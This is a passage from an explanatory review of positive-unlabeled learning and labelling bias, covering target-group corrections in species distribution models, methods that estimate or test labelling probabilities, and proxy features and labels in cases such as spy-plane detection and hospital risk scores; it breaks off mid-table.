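*Target-group backgrounds prove effective at correcting sampling bias in Maxent models* (Barber, Ball and colleagues, 2022) uses a record of sampling effort, which most modellers lack. The Hoverfly Recording Scheme has data on how many visits volunteers made to each square kilometre of Great Britain between 1983 and 2002. For 58 hoverfly species with more than 1,000 records each, the researchers fitted Maxent with an unlabeled crowd drawn according to the number of visits, and used the resulting maps as the standard. They then tried other crowds to see which produced maps closest to that standard.

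They also invented 50 species with known distributions and sampled them following the volunteers' pattern of visits. Models of these species corrected using the true sampling effort did as well as models trained on unbiased records. This supports using the corrected maps as a standard for the real hoverflies.

The uncorrected maps mostly showed survey effort. London and other cities in central and southern England scored high, and nearly all of Scotland scored low. This happened even for invented species that were common in the north.

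The target-group crowd, made from the records of all hoverflies, came closest to the standard, with the greatest overlap between maps and the smallest shift in the centre of each species' range. The other three corrections restricted the crowd to within 10 kilometres of a sighting, weighted it by human population, or weighted it by travel time from cities. All three improved the scores, but their maps often looked much like the uncorrected ones.

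The target group also overcorrected. Barber and colleagues converted each map to presence or absence with a cutoff of 0.5, then counted the areas that each method wrongly added or left out. The target group left out the least area but added the most, especially in the far north, where few volunteers had been. The researchers considered these additions minor compared with what the other methods missed. A conservation agency choosing where to search for a rare species might accept the extra area, but one choosing land to buy could waste money on it.

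### Neural networks

Since 2023, ecologists have increasingly trained single neural networks to map thousands of species at once, hoping that rare species can benefit from patterns learned from common ones. *On the selection and effectiveness of pseudo-absences for species distribution modeling* (Zbinden, van Tiel and colleagues, 2024) combines random and target-group background points in a network's loss, with a weight that sets how much each kind counts. Random points are useful because the target group may leave parts of a region empty. The loss also gives more weight to sightings of rarely recorded species, which would otherwise have little influence.

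DeepMaxent, which Ryckewaert, Marcos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Applying the maximum entropy principle to neural networks enhances multi-species distribution models*, keeps Maxent's exponential formula but replaces its ready-made squares, products and steps with features that a neural network learns. All the species share these features, and each has its own weights. For each species, training minimises

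−Σ (n_z / n) · log p(z),

where n_z is the number of records at site z and n is the total. This loss is smallest when the predicted distribution p matches the distribution of the records. Calculating p(z) exactly would require a sum over every site in the region, so each training step uses a small random batch of sites instead. To apply the target-group correction, the software draws the batches only from sites where somebody recorded a member of the group.

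Ryckewaert and colleagues tested DeepMaxent on the same 226 species. They averaged the AUC over the six regions, so the figures for the older methods differ slightly from those above.

| Method | Without target group | With target group |
|---|---|---|
| Maxent | 0.721 | 0.760 |
| Boosted regression trees | 0.718 | 0.757 |
| Network, separate yes/no prediction for each species | 0.719 | 0.763 |
| Network, which species a record belongs to | 0.731 | 0.745 |
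| DeepMaxent | 0.720 | 0.767 |

Without the target-group correction, DeepMaxent, a neural network, did no better than the original Maxent. The correction raised DeepMaxent's AUC by 0.047 overall, and from 0.593 to 0.732 in Ontario. When both methods used the correction, DeepMaxent's AUC was 0.007 higher than Maxent's.

Without the correction, the network that predicted which species a record belongs to did best. It compares species at each site, so much of the sampling effort they share cancels out. But this comparison discards information about how each species varies from place to place, and the network gained the least from the correction.

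A much larger test gave a similar result. In *SAGE*, Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5,771 plant species on about 90 million sightings from around the world, then tested them on 53,336 vegetation plots where botanists had listed every species. With the same network and no other weighting, the AUC was 0.801 with random background, 0.855 with target-group background and 0.845 with a mixture of the two. Changing the network design made less difference, with AUCs ranging from 0.843 to 0.848 across the six designs they tried.

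The best network reached 0.858 and random forests reached 0.859. Random forests average many decision trees and need a separate model for each species. The network did better on species that people rarely record. To reach its score, it needed the older corrections, including merging all the sightings within each square kilometre. Without merging, a sighting of one species could fall beside a background point supplied by another, so the training data contained identical conditions with opposite labels.

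Arens and colleagues also showed how little a count of records reveals about a species. They write the number of grid cells with a record as a product:

cells with a record = cells in the range × share visited × share of visited cells with the species.

The last factor again mixes how common a plant is with how often people report it, since edelweiss attracts more attention than grass. Half of the vegetation plots cover 100 square metres or less, but the models predict for whole square kilometres, so a plant can be absent from the plot and still grow nearby. The researchers found that this mismatch changed the models' scores but not their ranking.

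The largest of these models, OCELOT, came from Google in November 2026. van Merriënboer and colleagues trained it on about 2 billion records of 100,000 species. They present its output as relative occurrence and criticise earlier networks for treating missing records as absences. Relative occurrence suits one of the model's main uses, which is helping software to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. The formula is

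p(species | photo, place) ∝ p(species | photo) · p(species | record at this place) / p(species).

Two species might look the same in a photograph and each make up 1 percent of records worldwide. If the first makes up 3 percent of records in the area and the second makes up 0.5 percent, the first is six times as likely to be the one in the photograph. The calculation doesn't require knowing how much of the region either species occupies, but it assumes that cameras and people pick up the two species in similar proportions.

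Because such cameras often stand in remote places, the training reduces the influence of heavily visited places. A grid cell with 100 times as many records as another gets only 10 times the weight. The researchers tested the model on blocks of land up to 600 kilometres across that they had left out of training. Adding features from satellite images to the coordinates improved the model's ranking of species in these blocks by 51 percent. An earlier study had found that environmental features added almost nothing, but it had tested its model close to the training sites, where coordinates alone predict species well.

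### Adding surveys

Sightings alone can't show what share of sites a species occupies, whatever background they are compared with. Systematic surveys can, but they are expensive and cover far fewer places, so some researchers train on both kinds of data. Chopard and Rawlings, in *Enhancing Presence-Absence Prediction Models Using Presence-Only Data*, used about 5 million plant sightings and 90,000 surveys from Europe, supplied for a 2025 competition. They trained neural networks first on the sightings, then on the surveys. For each test site, the networks predicted the 25 most likely species out of 1,000.

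After training on sightings alone, two of the three networks did no better than predicting the same 25 most common species at every location. The third, which used two decades of satellite images, had an F1 score of 0.094, compared with 0.084 for that list. Further training on surveys raised its score to 0.178. Across the three networks, training on sightings before surveys improved the final score by about 7 percent compared with training on surveys alone.

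The networks trained on both kinds of data also had 20 training passes instead of 10, although Chopard and Rawlings report that longer training didn't help. The sightings covered places that the training surveys had largely missed, such as Switzerland, which had few training surveys but many test sites.

Most of what these networks learned about which plants grow together at a site came from the surveys, even though there were more than 50 times as many sightings. Sightings also outnumber surveys in smaller studies. *How to Optimize Multispecies Set Predictions in Presence-Absence Modeling?* (2026) combines 10,383 eBird checklists, treated as sightings, with 356 Breeding Bird Survey routes to study 27 bird species in the northeastern United States. The researchers used all the checklists for training, then held back whole blocks of survey routes in turn and judged the predictions only on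 those.

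## Can the labelling bias be estimated and removed?

An analyst can remove labelling bias only by adding information, because a low score could mean either that positives are rare or that people have missed them. Depending on the method, this information may be the labelling probabilities, a list of the features that affect labelling, an assumption about which positives are easiest to find, or facts about the population, such as the proportion of positives.

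### Weighting by known probabilities

One weighting method counts each labelled case as 1/c positives and 1 − 1/c negatives, and each unlabeled case as one negative. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) adapt this method to uneven labelling by replacing the constant c with e(x), which gives larger weights to labelled cases of a kind that people often miss.

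In the example of illness in two districts of 10,000 people, the totals come out right:

| District | Diagnosed | e(x) | Positives | Negatives from the diagnosed | Negatives from the crowd | Total negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.5 | 100 × 2 = 200 | 100 × (−1) = −100 | 9,900 | 9,800 |
| B | 40 | 0.1 | 40 × 10 = 400 | 40 × (−9) = −360 | 9,960 | 9,600 |

The weights also give the right average loss for any classifier. Write L₊ for the loss on a case when its target is "positive" and L₋ for the loss when its target is "negative". A positive has a label with probability e and otherwise counts as a negative, so its expected contribution is

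e · [L₊/e + (1 − 1/e) · L₋] + (1 − e) · L₋ = L₊.

A negative is never labelled, so it always contributes L₋. On average over repeated samples, the weighted loss therefore equals the loss on the true classes.

Small labelling probabilities make the weighted estimate noisy. The number of diagnoses in B has a standard deviation of 6, so multiplying it by ten gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 60, on a true total of 400. In A, the estimate's standard deviation is 14, on a total of 200. The paper's bound on this random error doesn't contain e(x), so it is too low when some probabilities are very small. If e(x) is zero for some kind of positive, weighting can't help, because there are no labelled cases of that kind to weight.

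Wrong probabilities do more damage. If the analyst uses an estimate ê(x), the weighted data contain e(x)/ê(x) times the true number of positives. Setting ê to 0.2 in B, twice the true value, reduces the number of ill people there from 400 to 200, the same as in A. Setting it to 0.05, half the true value, raises the number to 800. An underestimate adds more positives than an overestimate by the same factor removes. If every estimate is wrong by the same factor, the ranking does not change.

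Labelling probabilities can come from a survey, like the one that asked residents of Bogotá whether they had reported crimes to the police. A website may also keep a record of which items it showed to each user, and Kato and colleagues use such exposure data to correct for the items that users never saw. Another route is to rearrange the basic equation, as Kumagai and colleagues do:

e(x) = g(x) / p(y = 1 | x).

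Suppose a screening study found that 4 percent of people in district B are ill. Dividing the score of 0.4 percent by 4 percent gives a labelling probability of 0.1.

*Positive-Unlabeled Regression* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2026) also adapts the weighting to predict quantities rather than yes/no outcomes when the records contain only some of the true values.

### Estimating the probabilities with a neural network

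*PUe* adds the weighting to existing methods for training neural networks. It divides each labelled case's weight, 1/ê(x), by the sum of all these weights, then multiplies by a known prevalence π. An error that changes every estimate by the same factor therefore cancels. If the analyst's estimates for both districts were half the true probabilities, the unscaled weights would give 400 and 800 ill people. Rescaling them to the true total of 600 gives the correct 200 and 400.

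To estimate e(x), the software trains a separate network to distinguish labelled cases from the crowd, with a penalty that keeps the sum of its outputs close to the number of labels. But this network estimates g(x), which equals e(x) only where a case is certain to be positive. Assuming that certainty is reasonable for photographs of digits, since a 4 rarely looks like an odd number, but not for the districts, where g(x) is 0.01 in A and 0.004 in B. The weights, 1/g(x), would be 100 and 250, and multiplying them by the numbers of diagnoses gives 10,000 for each district, so the model would rate both as equally ill. Wherever the classes overlap, dividing by g(x) gives the weighted positives the same distribution as the crowd.

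The experiments used labels concentrated on a few kinds of positive. Among even digits, for instance, 65 percent of the labels went to one digit and 3 percent to another. The table gives accuracy for two training methods, the non-negative risk estimator and the later Dist-PU, both of which use π. The researchers did not know the true labelling probabilities for the brain scans.

| Method | Digits | Photographs of vehicles | Brain scans (Alzheimer's disease) |
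|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative risk | 87.8% | 82.5% | 69.2% |
| With estimated probabilities | 92.5% | 83.3% | 69.4% |
| With true probabilities | 92.9% | 84.2% | – |
| Dist-PU | 89.8% | 84.5% | 69.7% |
| With estimated probabilities | 92.6% | 87.0% | 70.5% |
| With true probabilities | 91.7% | 86.2% | – |

The correction helped most on digits, where the classes separate well. On the brain scans, the gains were about the size of the variation between runs. When the labels were spread evenly over the kinds of vehicle, accuracy was 91.8 percent with the correction and 91.9 percent without it. The gain also shrank when 86 percent of the labels went to one kind of vehicle, since the other kinds had too few labelled cases to weight. Correcting with a poor estimate of e(x) can reduce accuracy. On digits, estimating e(x) by logistic regression gave an accuracy of 86.2 percent, compared with 87.8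 percent without the correction.

### Naming the features that affect labelling

Bekker and colleagues also show how to estimate e(x) when it depends on only some of the features. In the districts, suppose the chance of a diagnosis depends only on where an ill person lives. Labelling is then random within each district, and an analyst can estimate a separate constant for each one. As with ordinary random labelling, this requires a further assumption, such as that some group contains only positives. Suppose a certain blood result occurs only in ill people, and 40 residents of each district have it. If clinics have diagnosed 20 of them in A and 4 in B, the labelling probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1.

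Splitting the data doesn't work for a continuous feature such as distance to a clinic, and several features together produce many small groups. Bekker and colleagues therefore fit a classifier f(x) and a labelling model e(x) together by expectation-maximization, a method that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting the models:

1. Train f(x) with the crowd as negatives, and use it to make a first estimate of e(x).
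2. Calculate the chance that each unlabeled case is positive, f(x) · (1 − e(x)) / (1 − f(x) · e(x)).
3. Retrain f(x) on a reweighted crowd, as Elkan and Noto do, with this chance as each case's weight as a positive.
4. Retrain e(x) to predict which cases have labels. It uses only the chosen features and weights each case by its chance of being positive.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the fit and the labelling probabilities stop changing.

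The researchers tested the method on eight datasets, adding up to four artificial yes/no features that controlled labelling. The labelling probabilities ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. The method's average rank on AUC was significantly better than those of three alternatives: treating the crowd as negatives, and two methods that assume random labelling. Treating the crowd as negatives sometimes beat the methods that assume random labelling. Those methods are designed to flag the right number of cases, so if they pick the wrong ones they produce false alarms as well as misses.

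On seven of the datasets, the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities was below 0.1, which Bekker and colleagues call very accurate. But guessing 0.5 for every case would have given an error of at most 0.09, because every true probability was within 0.3 of 0.5. Many of the errors were close to zero, which is better evidence that the method recovered e(x).

The algorithm was also given the features that controlled labelling. Suppose doctors diagnose older patients more readily, but the analyst lists only district as affecting labelling. The labelling model then can't account for the extra diagnoses among older people, so the classifier treats age as a sign of illness. Overlapping classes are also a problem, because step 3 trains the classifier towards its own earlier guesses. For such data, Bekker and colleagues recommend keeping the estimate of e(x) and retraining the classifier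 with the 1/e(x) weights.

### Two logistic curves

The double logistic model of Furmańczyk and colleagues lets the same features affect both class and labelling. Their theory tells the two curves apart by assuming that the class curve has the larger coefficients, measured by the sum of their absolute values. If the features predict access to a clinic more strongly than they predict illness, this rule picks the wrong curve.

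The direct approach looks for the two curves that make the observed labels most probable, by maximising

Σ [s · log(f(x)e(x)) + (1 − s) · log(1 − f(x)e(x))].

This function can have several peaks, and in the experiments the direct approach did worse than an alternative called Two Models. Two Models starts with a crude guess for e(x), halfway between g(x) and 1. It fits the classifier with weights based on that guess, then combines the labelled cases with the high-scoring unlabeled cases to form a set of probable positives. An ordinary logistic regression of the labels on the features within this set gives a new e(x), and the process repeats.

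The cutoff for the set depends on the share of all cases that have labels. If a fifth have labels, an unlabeled case must score higher than the lowest fifth of the labelled ones to enter the set. A lower cutoff adds more hidden positives but also more negatives, which lower the estimate of e(x).

The tests covered eight real datasets and two artificial ones. In one test, the labelling probability depended on five features and lay between 0.2 and 0.6. In that test, Two Models produced the probabilities closest to those of a model trained on the true classes for eight of the ten datasets, and it had the highest accuracy for five. The other methods included Bekker and colleagues' method and LBE, another expectation-maximization method. When the labelling probability followed a logistic curve, LBE had the best average rank for accuracy. When labelling was random and most positives had labels,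 Two Models did much worse than the others on the adult income data.

A simplified version never updated the crude initial guess for e(x). It took half a second on the largest dataset, compared with 11.5 seconds for the full method, and did surprisingly well. On the diabetes data it beat every other method, even though labelling wasn't random. So good accuracy in these tests is weak evidence that a method has found the true labelling probabilities.

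### Assuming an order

If cases that are more likely to be positive are also easier to find when they are positive, g(x) already ranks cases correctly, so the analyst needs a new cutoff but no estimate of e(x). Kato and colleagues' 2019 method relies on a similar assumption, and they report better results than earlier PU methods on several real datasets.

One simple threshold flags the highest-scoring share π of cases, so that the number flagged equals the number of positives. This doesn't always give the fewest errors. Suppose 100 patients have severe symptoms and 80 of them are ill, while 900 have mild symptoms and 180 of them are ill. Flagging 260 patients includes all the severe cases and 160 mild ones, and produces about 296 errors, compared with 200 if only the severe cases are flagged.

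A stricter assumption gives probabilities as well as an order. *PUe* describes a version in which the labelling probability is proportional to the true probability, e(x) = k · p(y = 1 | x), and at least one kind of case is certain to be positive. Then

g(x) = k · p(y = 1 | x)²,

and k is the highest score. If that is 0.5, a case with a score of 0.125 has a true probability of √(0.125/0.5), or 0.5. Dividing by a constant c of 0.5 would have given 0.25.

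In *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025) also avoid estimating a labelling probability for each case. They replace several common assumptions about labelling with a more general one and use results from robust statistics, which studies how estimates behave when a model is wrong. They report more accurate predictions and shorter running times than the best existing methods.

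Adjusting the threshold can correct a model that flags too few cases, but it can't correct one that ranks cases in the wrong order. In the districts, any cutoff on g(x) that flags B also flags A, where half as many people are ill.

### Using facts about the population

*Generative and Discriminative Learning with Unknown Labeling Bias* (Dudík and Phillips, 2008) assumes that the chance of a label depends on the class but not on the features. For species records, this means that every presence has the same unknown chance of being reported and absences are never reported. The method deals with unknown prevalence. Despite the paper's title, it does not correct for uneven survey effort, which Dudík and Phillips leave to the target-group background.

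The user supplies a default prevalence ν. The method then looks for the estimate with the smallest log loss in the worst case, over all the populations that could have produced the data. For Maxent's distribution over sites, p(z), the solution is

p(y = 1 | z) = ν · m(z) / (1 − ν + ν · m(z)), where m(z) = p(z) · exp(H)

and H is the entropy of that distribution. A typical recorded site has m(z) close to 1 and therefore a probability close to ν. Take the three sites with 0, 50 and 100 percent forest cover, where p(z) is 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57 and H is 0.96. A default of 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.43 and 0.60. A default of 0.2 gives 0.08, 0.16 and 0.27, so the user's guess still matters a great deal.

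Dudík and Phillips tested the method on the 226 species from six regions. The formula doesn't change the order of the sites, so Maxent's AUC stayed at 0.758 whatever the default. The log loss on the survey data was less sensitive to the default than when they used ν directly as the prevalence. The rarer the species, the more this helped. A second version, based on logistic regression, did poorly for common species.

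An analyst who knows the prevalence also knows how many positives to look for in the crowd, which is 460 people for the two districts. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk, in *One-Class Classification Approach to Variational Learning from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, look for them with a network that generates artificial cases. The network describes each real case by two sets of hidden variables, one for its class and one for its labelling. It then combines the variables of similar labelled and unlabeled cases to produce imitations of the missed positives. A one-class classifier picks the real unlabeled cases that most resemble the imitations, up to the number that π implies, and the final classifier trains on them as positives.

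The researchers report that this approach beat Bekker and colleagues' method and LBE on accuracy and F1 score, especially when few positives had labels. It usually raises precision but lowers recall somewhat. The method has no explicit formula for e(x), but it still assumes that the network can separate class from labelling correctly. If the network treats a sign of good access to clinics as a sign of illness, the imitations will be wrong.

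### A second crowd

The positives a model has to find may differ from the ones it learned from. Spammers, for instance, change their messages to get past filters. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) allows the positives to change completely as long as the negatives stay the same. The user supplies labelled positives, an unlabeled crowd from the same source, a second unlabeled crowd from the population where the model will be used, and the share of positives in each crowd.

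Suppose an inbox received 1,000 messages last year. 400 were spam, none with attachments, and 600 were genuine, a quarter of them with attachments. This year it received another 1,000 messages, of which half were spam and 500 had attachments. If genuine mail hasn't changed, a quarter of this year's 500 genuine messages, or 125, have attachments. The other 375 messages with attachments must be spam. The analyst has learned that attachments are now a sign of spam without using any labels from this year.

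The two-step method does this subtraction with classifiers:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled positives and the first crowd, and use it to weight each member of that crowd by its chance of being negative.
2. Train a second classifier to distinguish these weighted negatives from the second crowd. This is PU learning with the classes reversed, since the known cases are now the negatives.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also offer a variant that reuses the labelled positives in step 2, and a single-step method that combines both subtractions in one formula for the risk. The table shows error rates for the basic two-step method. The covariate-shift method used for comparison is Sakai and Shimizu's, which assumes that the same features always imply the same chance of being positive.

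| Task | Non-negative risk | Covariate shift | Two-step | Trained on the true classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd digits, all kinds labelled | 5.5% | 8.6% | 11.6% | 2.8% |
| Odd digits, only 7s and 9s labelled | 35.1% | 26.8% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| 5s and 7s, only 1s and 3s labelled | 30.9% | 17.1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Spam from 2007, labels from 2005 | 40.5% | 34.6% | 25.1% | 0.6% |

The two-step method made far fewer errors than the non-negative risk when the positives changed, but about twice as many when they didn't. The spam test broke the assumption about negatives, because the genuine mail from 2005 came largely from the company Enron and the genuine mail from 2007 came mostly from a university. The method still did better than the others, but it misclassified a quarter of the messages. In the inbox example, if half of this year's genuine mail had attachments, the subtraction would still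 put the chance that a message with an attachment is spam at 75 percent, when the true chance would be 50 percent.

This method corrects for a change between two populations but not for uneven labelling within the first, since step 1 assumes that the labelled positives are representative of the first crowd's positives. If they aren't, Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest using a method for biased labels in that step. On data designed to suit Kato and colleagues' order-based method, Hammoudeh and Lowd's own methods generally did better, and they concluded that the assumption about order allows for only a small shift.

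### Testing whether labelling was random

Methods for biased labels can do worse than simpler ones when labelling is random. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, compared the two kinds on data where every positive had the same chance of being labelled. On small photographs, the simple method was 81 percent accurate, while LBE, a method for biased labels, was 72 percent accurate. LBE also took 3 to 14 times as long on most of the datasets. The paper therefore proposes a test for random labelling to help analysts choose between the two kinds.

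The test relies on the fact that, under random labelling, labelled positives have the same distribution of features as all positives. It needs the prevalence π and works as follows:

1. Train g(x) and rank the unlabeled cases by score.
2. Add the highest-scoring ones to the labelled cases until the set is as large as the expected number of positives.
3. Measure how much the features of the labelled cases differ from those of the whole set.
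4. Assign labels at random within the set, measure the difference again, and repeat this 300 times.
5. Reject random labelling if fewer than 5 percent of the random differences are as large as the real one.

The researchers tried four measures of difference and recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They sum this gap over all the features. On seven real datasets with random labels, this version raised false alarms no more than 5 percent of the time.

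The test's ability to detect bias varied widely. The table shows the share of repetitions in which it detected the bias. Labelling probabilities follow a logistic curve whose input is either a single feature or the combination of features that best predicts the class. When the curve is centred on zero, moving the input from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 27 to 73 percent with the mild bias and from 12 to 88 percent with the strong bias.

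| Dataset | One feature, mild | One feature, strong | Combination, mild | Combination, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 24% | 74% | 95% | 100% |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin diagnostic) | 91% | 100% | 20% | 79% |
| Banknotes | 100% | 100% | 46% | 99% |
| Image segments | 40% | 95% | 6% | 30% |

On the image segments, the test detected the mild bias in the combined features about as often as it would raise a false alarm when there is no bias. Passing the test may therefore mean only that the test wasn't sensitive enough to detect the bias.

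Even with more data, the scores g(x) alone couldn't rule out random labelling, because any set of scores could have come from random labelling with a constant c at least as high as the highest score. Knowing π fixes c, but random labelling can then be ruled out only if some score exceeds c. In the districts, c is 0.233 and the highest score is 0.01, so the data are compatible with random labelling even though the labelling was far from random. The test can detect bias in such data only because step 2 assumes that the positives are the highest-scoring cases.

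A test based on this assumption can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a bird lives in 200 old woods and in 100 swamps that no birdwatcher visits, and birdwatchers have recorded it in a random half of the old woods. An analyst who estimates π by assuming random labelling will expect 200 positives. The test will then compare the labelled old woods with all the old woods, find no difference, and miss the bias against swamps. In the earlier region of 1,200 woods, labelling was random but the classes overlapped. Step 2 would select 200 old woods and 40 young ones, although the bird lives in 180 old woods and 60 young ones. Old woods make up 83 percent of the selected set but 75 percent of the labelled cases, so with enough data the test would report a bias that doesn't exist.

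Teisseyre and colleagues prove that the test controls false alarms if step 2 finds exactly the true positives. In their experiments, setting π too high often caused too many false alarms, because negatives then entered the set. A follow-up paper, *Identifying Labeling Mechanism in Positive–Unlabeled Learning under Unknown Class Prior*, presents a method that doesn't require π. The method builds several sets of probable positives, each with a different limit on the expected share of negatives, tests the labels against each set, and adjusts the result for the number of tests.

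## When do the features stand in for something else?

A positive-versus-unlabeled classifier uses any feature that separates the labelled cases from the crowd, whatever the reason for the separation. Suppose 40 of a region's 1,000 sites have a sighting of a bird, and a decision tree has to choose its first yes/no question from two candidates:

| Question | Sites where the answer is yes | Sightings there | Other sites | Sightings there |
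|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there old forest? | 200 | 24 (12%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Is there a road within a kilometre? | 200 | 32 (16%) | 800 | 8 (1%) |

The tree splits on roads because that question separates the labels more sharply. The calculation uses only these counts, so it would give the same result if the bird really preferred roadsides.

A feature can separate the labels for three reasons:

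- It marks the class. The bird nests in old trees, so it lives at more of the sites with old forest.
- It marks who was looked at. Birdwatchers travel by car, so they find more of the birds that live near roads.
- It marks a different group that behaves alike. A low hoot separates recordings of an owl from most other recordings, but some doves sound much the same.

In the equation g(x) = e(x) · p(y = 1 | x), the term p(y = 1 | x) represents the effect of the class, and e(x) represents the effect of survey effort. A group of lookalikes lowers p(y = 1 | x) for every case that shares the feature, but the model can learn this only if the training crowd contains enough lookalikes.

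### Ridges and fertile soil

Phillips and colleagues imagine a region where roads follow the ridges and towns stand on the most fertile soil. If people record a species mainly beside roads and near towns, a model with a random background will associate the species with ridges and fertile soil, because these features indicate where the roads and towns are. This can happen even if the modeller never gives the model a map of roads or towns. The model would then give high scores to remote ridges that the species may never have reached. A botanist might see nothing wrong with the result, since many plants do grow better on fertile soil.

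Soil can also mislead in the other direction, because people have transformed more of the fertile land than of the dry or infertile land. Even a new survey would find many species mostly on poor ground. A model trained on those records could correctly predict where a plant lives now, but a conservationist who used it to choose sites for replanting would draw the wrong conclusion about soil.

Some ecologists try to separate a species' density from its chance of being reported. They model both, then map only the density. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) describes this approach for cases where the chance of a report depends mainly on a few known features, such as distance from a road or a large city. It works only if some ridges have no road and some roads run elsewhere, because otherwise the modeller can't tell from the data whether the sightings are due to the ridges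 or the roads. The modeller also has to assume that roads don't affect the species itself.

### Spy planes and skydivers

BuzzFeed News found lookalikes when it used a classifier to search for surveillance planes over the United States. As *How BuzzFeed News revealed hidden spy planes in US airspace* (2017) explains, the reporters had four months of flight-tracking data on almost 20,000 planes. For each plane, they calculated turning rates, speeds, altitudes, flight durations and the area each flight covered. They added the manufacturer, the model and the four-digit "squawk" codes that the plane's transponder emitted. They then trained a random forest to distinguish almost 100 known FBI and Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planes from 500 planes chosen at random.

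The model put most weight on turning rate, because spy planes tend to fly in tight circles. Planes that carry skydivers also circle over a small area, and the model flagged several of them.

A small crowd can make such lookalikes score very high. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 planes circle for surveillance, half of them already known, and another 100 circle for skydiving. A random 500 of the 19,900 planes not already known would include, on average, 2.5 of the hidden surveillance planes and 2.5 of the skydiving planes. A model whose only feature is turning rate would then train on 100 labelled planes that circle and about 5 unlabeled ones, so it would score every circling plane at about 0.95. But only half of the 200 circling planes not already known would be surveillance planes. A larger crowd would lower the score without separating the two groups. To separate them, the model would need a feature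 on which they differ, perhaps how steeply they climb and descend, and enough skydiving planes in training to learn the difference.

The same tendency to flag similar planes made the search useful. The labelled planes belonged to the FBI and DHS, but the model also found planes belonging to the US Marshals, county sheriffs, military contractors and Air Force special operations. A sheriff's plane and a skydiving plane both resemble an FBI plane, and the purpose of the search determines which is a discovery and which is a false alarm. Intelligence agencies look for suspects using travel patterns and social ties, which can likewise pick out people who only resemble suspects.

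The reporters used the scores as a first screen, then investigated the candidates. One flagged aircraft transmitted the code of a powered parachute, and another transmitted the code of a photographer's small drone. The reporters worked out from the circling locations and registration histories that both were Air Force U-28A spy planes, still using codes from old civilian registrations. In another case, the head of a company called SciFly said its plane had been watching porpoises in the San Francisco Bay Area. A marine mammal centre that worked with the company said the dates didn't match, and most of the circling was over land. US Special Operations Command later confirmed that the flights supported naval training.

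Some features may also have reflected how the known planes were found. BuzzFeed News (2016) had found them by searching the federal aircraft register for DHS and for companies already identified as FBI fronts. MPR News' *How the FBI’s aerial surveillance program was unmasked* (2015) describes one of the earlier searches for such companies. John Wiseman, an engineer in Los Angeles, searched his log of about 15,000 aircraft for the squawk codes 4414 and 4415 and found eight planes that had used them, all registered to companies with generic names. If planes like these were among the labelled ones, a model that relied on squawk codes would partly repeat Wiseman's search and favour FBI planes over those of agencies that use other codes.

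### When the label is the proxy

In these examples, the label records the right thing, such as a confirmed bird or surveillance plane, but a feature stands in for something else. A proxy feature is an input that predicts the label because it correlates with how people assigned the labels or with some other trait. A proxy label is a recorded outcome that the deployer uses in place of the one they care about.

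*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of a proxy label, commercial software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. Every patient had a recorded cost, so there was no unlabeled crowd, and the problem came entirely from choosing cost as the outcome to predict.

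The researchers compared the software's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. In the simulation, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

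The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons given in the paper include barriers to getting care and less trust in the health system. The accurate cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' need relative to White patients', even though race was not among the software's features.

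Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the outcome. The table describes the patients in the top 3 percent of each model's scores.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
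| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differed modestly in how much cost and illness they captured, but the share of Black patients almost doubled across them. The software's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A model that used the same features but predicted a combined index of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

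Somebody has to notice that a label is a proxy before they can change it. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that dataset documentation state who chose the labels and flag any proxies, such as cost used as a proxy for need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares possible labels using a measure based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on this measure when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when it was chronic conditions. An analyst needs a second label to make this comparison.

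### Does leaving out a feature help?

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a feature can make predictions worse when the label is a proxy. Many modellers include every feature they have because they expect training to ignore the useless ones. But they should leave out a feature if, among cases that are alike on all the other features, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. This matters for positive-unlabeled data because the label s is a proxy for the true class y.

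Their main example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. A version with two features shows how the signs can differ. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, and the same 200 in each commit crimes every year. Each year, police arrest a random half of the offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and a random tenth in the other, and never arrest an innocent person. The features are the neighbourhood and whether police arrested the person last year.

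| Neighbourhood and record | People | Will offend this year | Police will arrest this year |
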